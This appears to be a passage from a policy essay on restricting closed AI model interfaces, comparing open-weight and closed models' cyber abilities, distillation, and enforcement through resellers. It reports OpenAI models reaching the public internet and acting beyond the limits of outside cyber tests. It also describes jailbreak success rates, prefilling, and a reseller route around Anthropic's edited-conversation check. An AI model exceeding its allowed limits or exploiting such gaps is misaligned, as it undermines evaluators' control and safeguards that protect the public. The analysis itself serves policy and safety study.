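An independent body could choose which researchers get access. Bucknall and Trager suggest a board separate from the company's own research, and Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends an independently mediated programme. Either would have to decide who counts as a researcher. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) warns that access programmes could entrench existing inequalities among researchers. A well-known laboratory will also find it easier to show that its security is good enough.

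Secrecy terms can hide these problems from the public. Participants in the forum discussion disagreed about whether evaluators should say what access they have. One thought that disclosure would bring companies many requests from other organisations, which might make them less willing to grant access at all. Others replied that companies can easily say no, and that the public needs to know if an evaluator had to test a model with its safeguards on. The second view is more convincing, because readers can't interpret a clean result without knowing what the evaluator could test.

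Apollo Research negotiated the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI, and it has already used that right. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the project. Researchers at Nightingale said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

Relying on special access also delays research. A researcher with an ordinary account can start on the day a model comes out, while one who needs special access has to apply, negotiate terms and perhaps pass a security review. By the time the study is finished, the company may have replaced the model. Other researchers can check the result only if they get the same access and the company keeps the old version running.

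Privileged accounts also create risks. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by evaluators unlikely, but note that a malicious evaluator could use a model without safeguards to plan a cyberattack, and that evaluators who work for several companies might carry secrets between them. In the incidents OpenAI has reported, by contrast, its models reached the public internet and acted beyond the intended limits of outside tests of cyber ability, including one by the UK AI Security Institute. The evaluators had reduced safeguards for a legitimate purpose, and the weak point was the test environment.

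Security measures can reduce both kinds of risk. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, recommends time-limited access and a matrix that matches each form of access to its risks. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analyses on the company's computers without being able to copy the model. The precautions should depend on what the researcher needs. A model without safeguards should run on an isolated network, but a short list of token probabilities, without control over logit bias, reveals so little that a provider could offer it to any researcher who registers.

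## Do open-weight models and rival providers undo the benefit?

A researcher who can't get special access to a closed model can download an open-weight one and read its token probabilities, write the start of its replies, fine-tune it and see its raw reasoning, but so can a criminal. An obvious objection is therefore that restrictions on closed models mainly burden honest customers, because the people they are meant to stop can switch to an open-weight model.

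In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) applied this reasoning to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. Uren agreed with the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) that it was no longer possible to keep such abilities from people who would misuse them.

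Some open-weight models can be misused with little or no jailbreaking. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple attacks got past the safeguards of its successor, GLM-5.3, 64 to 100% of the time in simulated tests, but failed against Claude. They work at Anthropic, which develops Claude and competes with Zhipu.

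Someone who runs a model privately also avoids the query limits, monitoring and bans that make hidden information harder to recover. Each attempt may cost less too. In UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, one attempt at a simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2.

### How large is the gap?

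The better open-weight models are, the more this objection matters. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

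Attackers had to wait 64 days, until Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November. The lag has since grown to 93 days only because nobody has released a better open-weight model. So for about two months, safeguards on Fable 5.1 could keep its general level of ability from people who download models. No open-weight model yet matches Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368 to Kimi's 337.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a study by the research group Epoch AI, estimated it at six to seven months in October. UK AISI estimated it at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten for most of 2025. UK AISI later found, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that Kimi did about as well on three simulated networks as a closed model released roughly five months before Kimi's weights.

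All these figures depend on which tests are used. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, possibly because developers can prepare their models for tests they have seen. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, quotes a different Artificial Analysis score that put the open-weight Kimi ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra in October, behind only Claude Opus 5.5.

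A large model also needs expensive hardware. According to a 2025 finding listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, models that fit on consumer graphics cards catch up with the best models within a year. Someone using only a home computer may therefore have to wait longer for a comparable model than someone who can rent a server.

### What a few months can buy

A delay helps most if defenders can use it to remove the danger permanently. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 flaws in widely used software, and defenders with early access fix 150 a month. If attackers get an equally good model after two months, 700 flaws remain, compared with 100 if they get it after six months.

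Fasano and colleagues report that trusted organisations used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before GLM-5.3 made similar abilities available to everyone about five months later. Not all of those vulnerabilities were necessarily fixed. Anthropic also gained this time by limiting who could use the model, so the case is evidence that a delay is valuable, but not that removing prefilling or log probabilities would produce one.

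Defenders can also use a delay to change how they work. Developers of open-source software often publish a fix before users receive the update, which gives attackers a chance to study it. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Restrictions on closed models can't stop this now that GLM-5.3's weights are public. But if a developer had used the months before their release to get updates to users sooner, attackers would have less time to exploit each fix.

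Delaying a would-be attacker's access to a model's help is less useful where defences take years to build. Six months isn't long enough to develop and stockpile a vaccine against a new pathogen, so a delay of that length mostly postpones the danger. A delay doesn't help at all with tasks that older open-weight models already do well, such as writing a convincing phishing email.

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) doubts that the stakes are as high as the AI companies suggest. Lambert had argued that if the weights of Claude Mythos Preview had leaked in April, attacks would have increased but risk would not have jumped suddenly, since GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month without much visible change. After a wave of serious vulnerabilities emerged in October, Lambert largely held to this view, but nervously, and was less sure that "fine" was the right word.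 Lambert also notes that finding a flaw is only one of several steps in an attack.

If Lambert is right, a few months' delay prevents some crime and disruption but no catastrophe. That benefit would still justify a restriction that causes users little inconvenience, such as a ban on prefilling for customers who have structured outputs, but it would be a weaker reason for closing fine-tuning entirely.

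A single restriction also rarely achieves the whole delay. If a provider removes prefilling but another jailbreak still works, an attacker can use the closed model on the day it comes out. The six-month delay in cybersecurity is the most that all of a provider's safeguards can achieve together.

### Restrictions that work whatever attackers can download

The objection applies to restrictions against harmful assistance, but much less to the others:

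| Restriction | Purpose | Effect once attackers have an equally good open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| No prefilling or fine-tuning, short inputs | Preventing harmful assistance | Small, because attackers can use the other model |
| Limits on an agent's tools | Protecting the user's data and money | Unchanged, because attackers need that particular agent |
| No logit bias | Protecting the model's parameters | Unchanged, though the secret may be worth less |
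| Hidden reasoning | Preventing distillation | Small for that model, but still useful for better ones |

A thief who wants a confidential contract from an employee's email has to hijack the assistant that can read that email. Downloading an open-weight model such as Kimi doesn't give the thief access to the email. A capable open-weight model might even help the thief write better prompt injections, which would make limits on the assistant's tools more valuable.

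Hidden reasoning is a special case because it may affect the size of the gap. If rivals build open-weight models by distilling closed ones, making distillation harder by hiding reasoning gives every other safeguard more time to work. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, didn't respond to a request for comment.

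But open-weight developers have stayed close to the leaders without reasoning traces to copy. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, two months before OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, and Raschka's index puts it 71 days behind. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, scores it lower, at 86 against 95.5 for GPT-4o, and says an open model first matched GPT-4o in December 2024, which makes the gap about seven months. Hiding traces may lengthen the lag, but these figures give no reason to expect it to grow to several years.

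The gap also determines how much restrictions hinder honest users. Someone who wants to study calibration can use token probabilities from Kimi, which is a few months behind the best models. UK AISI adds that users of open-weight models can keep their data private and that no provider can alter or withdraw the models. But these models don't help a researcher who wants to study GPT-6 Astra itself.

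### When a rival offers the missing feature

Customers can get the reasoning traces that OpenAI and Anthropic withhold without running an open-weight model themselves. When Willison tried Kimi K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's API, it returned a reasoning trace. The model cost $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. A shop that needs to see why its assistant issued a wrong refund might reasonably switch.

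Moonshot's openness does little to spread dangerous abilities further, because anyone who distils Kimi is copying a model that is already public. A closed rival with a better model could do more damage by leaving a feature open, which is why the proposal was for all major providers to end prefilling together. OpenAI's closure of its fine-tuning service is likewise less effective because Microsoft and Google still offer fine-tuning on their clouds.

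### Enforcement through resellers and cloud hosts

Many customers reach closed models through an intermediary. OpenRouter, for example, offers models from many companies through one API and passes each request to a host. In October 2026, OpenRouter's *Claude Fable 5.1 Migration Guide* said that requests sent through its service were exempt from Anthropic's check for edited conversations, so an edit that caused an error on Anthropic's own API would be accepted through OpenRouter.

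That blanket exemption has ended. By late November, the OpenRouter guide said that enforcement depended on which host served the request. It advised developers not to rely on edits succeeding, because some hosts already returned the error and others could start at any time. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* page, for instance, says that Amazon's service returns an error if a request contains altered earlier turns.

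The exemption probably arose because the check on Fable 5.1 doesn't cover older accounts. If an intermediary sends all its customers' requests through its own older account, even new customers avoid the check. Anthropic closed this gap on Fable 5.2 by applying the check to all accounts, including those on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds.

The problem doesn't arise with every intermediary. LiteLLM is software that lets developers use many providers' models in one format. Developers can connect it to their own Anthropic accounts, and its documentation warns that the check applies to the newer ones.

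Intermediaries also can't restore information that the model's host never returns. OpenRouter's request format still has fields for logit bias and log probabilities, for models that support them, but using those fields in a request to GPT-6 Astra doesn't make OpenAI return log probabilities. Forced tool calls on Fable 5.1 also fail through OpenRouter, because the request is rejected before the model answers. A rule that applies to every request is therefore harder to get around through a reseller than one that depends on who the customer is.

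Hosts may have little commercial reason to reject edited conversations. By default, OpenRouter chooses among hosts by price, speed and reliability, and a host that rejects edited conversations could look less reliable to developers whose software edits them. Slower distillation, meanwhile, mainly benefits the company that made the model. Anthropic therefore has to require its hosts to enforce the check, or run it itself.

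### Safety or revenue?

Limits on distillation protect a provider's income as well as the public. A customer that uses a billion output tokens a month would pay $20,000 for Claude Opus 5.5 or $10,000 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. If distillation helps Moonshot offer similar quality at the lower price, Anthropic could lose the customer even if Kimi were perfectly safe. Critics can point out that OpenAI cited competitive advantage as a reason when it first hid its models' reasoning, and that Anthropic's terms forbid customers from building competing models.

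Anthropic replies that distilled models can gain abilities without its safeguards. The tests of GLM-5.3 partly support this, since they found strong hacking abilities and weak safeguards, but they don't establish how much of the hacking ability came from distillation. Zhipu did hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

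Both motives are probably real, and a profitable restriction can still make people safer. The providers' willingness to turn away distillers' money doesn't settle which motive matters more, because a company that cared only about profit would also give up some sales today to avoid a cheaper competitor tomorrow. More useful evidence would come from cases where safety and revenue point in different directions:

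- **Older models.** Ergo now scores as high as Claude Fable 5 did in June. Once open-weight models also match Fable 5's dangerous abilities, hiding its reasoning does little for safety. A provider concerned mainly with safety could then start showing it, while one protecting sales would wait until the model stopped earning money.
- **Safe competitors.** A provider worried about missing safeguards could license its traces to a rival that accepted equally strong safeguards and outside tests. Refusing at any price would suggest that it mainly wanted to avoid competition.
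- **Researchers.** Showing traces to academics on a secure system would cost little revenue. If a provider refused that too, it would need to explain what risk remained.

The breadth of a restriction is a poorer test of whether it serves safety or commercial interests. Anthropic's check may look like commercial protection because it covers conversations about parcels as well as cyberattacks. But a broad rule could have a safety purpose if OpenAI is right that models can learn wider skills from traces of permitted work.

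### Guidance and joint action

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, recommends in its 2025 list of risks for language model applications that developers restrict or obscure log probabilities and logit biases in API responses. This advice suits the online shop, whose customers have no use for the numbers, but it is less convincing for a provider, whose customers may need a short list of probabilities to set thresholds.

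In its January 2025 draft guidance on misuse, NIST, the American standards agency, emphasised marginal risk, the risk that a model adds beyond what people can already do with other tools. By that standard, a provider should review its restrictions against harmful assistance whenever a strong open-weight model comes out, and drop those that no longer prevent anything. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) produces some of the evidence for such a review. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI judged that the model was probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks at its release, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

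If providers agreed to restrict their interfaces in the same way, attackers couldn't switch to the least strict provider, but honest customers couldn't either. Competition law generally treats an agreement among rivals more strictly than the same decision by each company alone. If the leading providers privately agreed to stop offering log probabilities, a developer who needed them would have no comparable closed model to switch to, so the providers would no longer risk losing that developer's business.

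Companies can share information about attackers without agreeing on which features to sell. If they do want common limits, a voluntary public standard would be easier to defend than a private agreement, especially if customers and researchers helped write it. The standard could name the attack each limit is meant to stop and require a review when open-weight models catch up, so that the safety limits don't permanently restrict competition.
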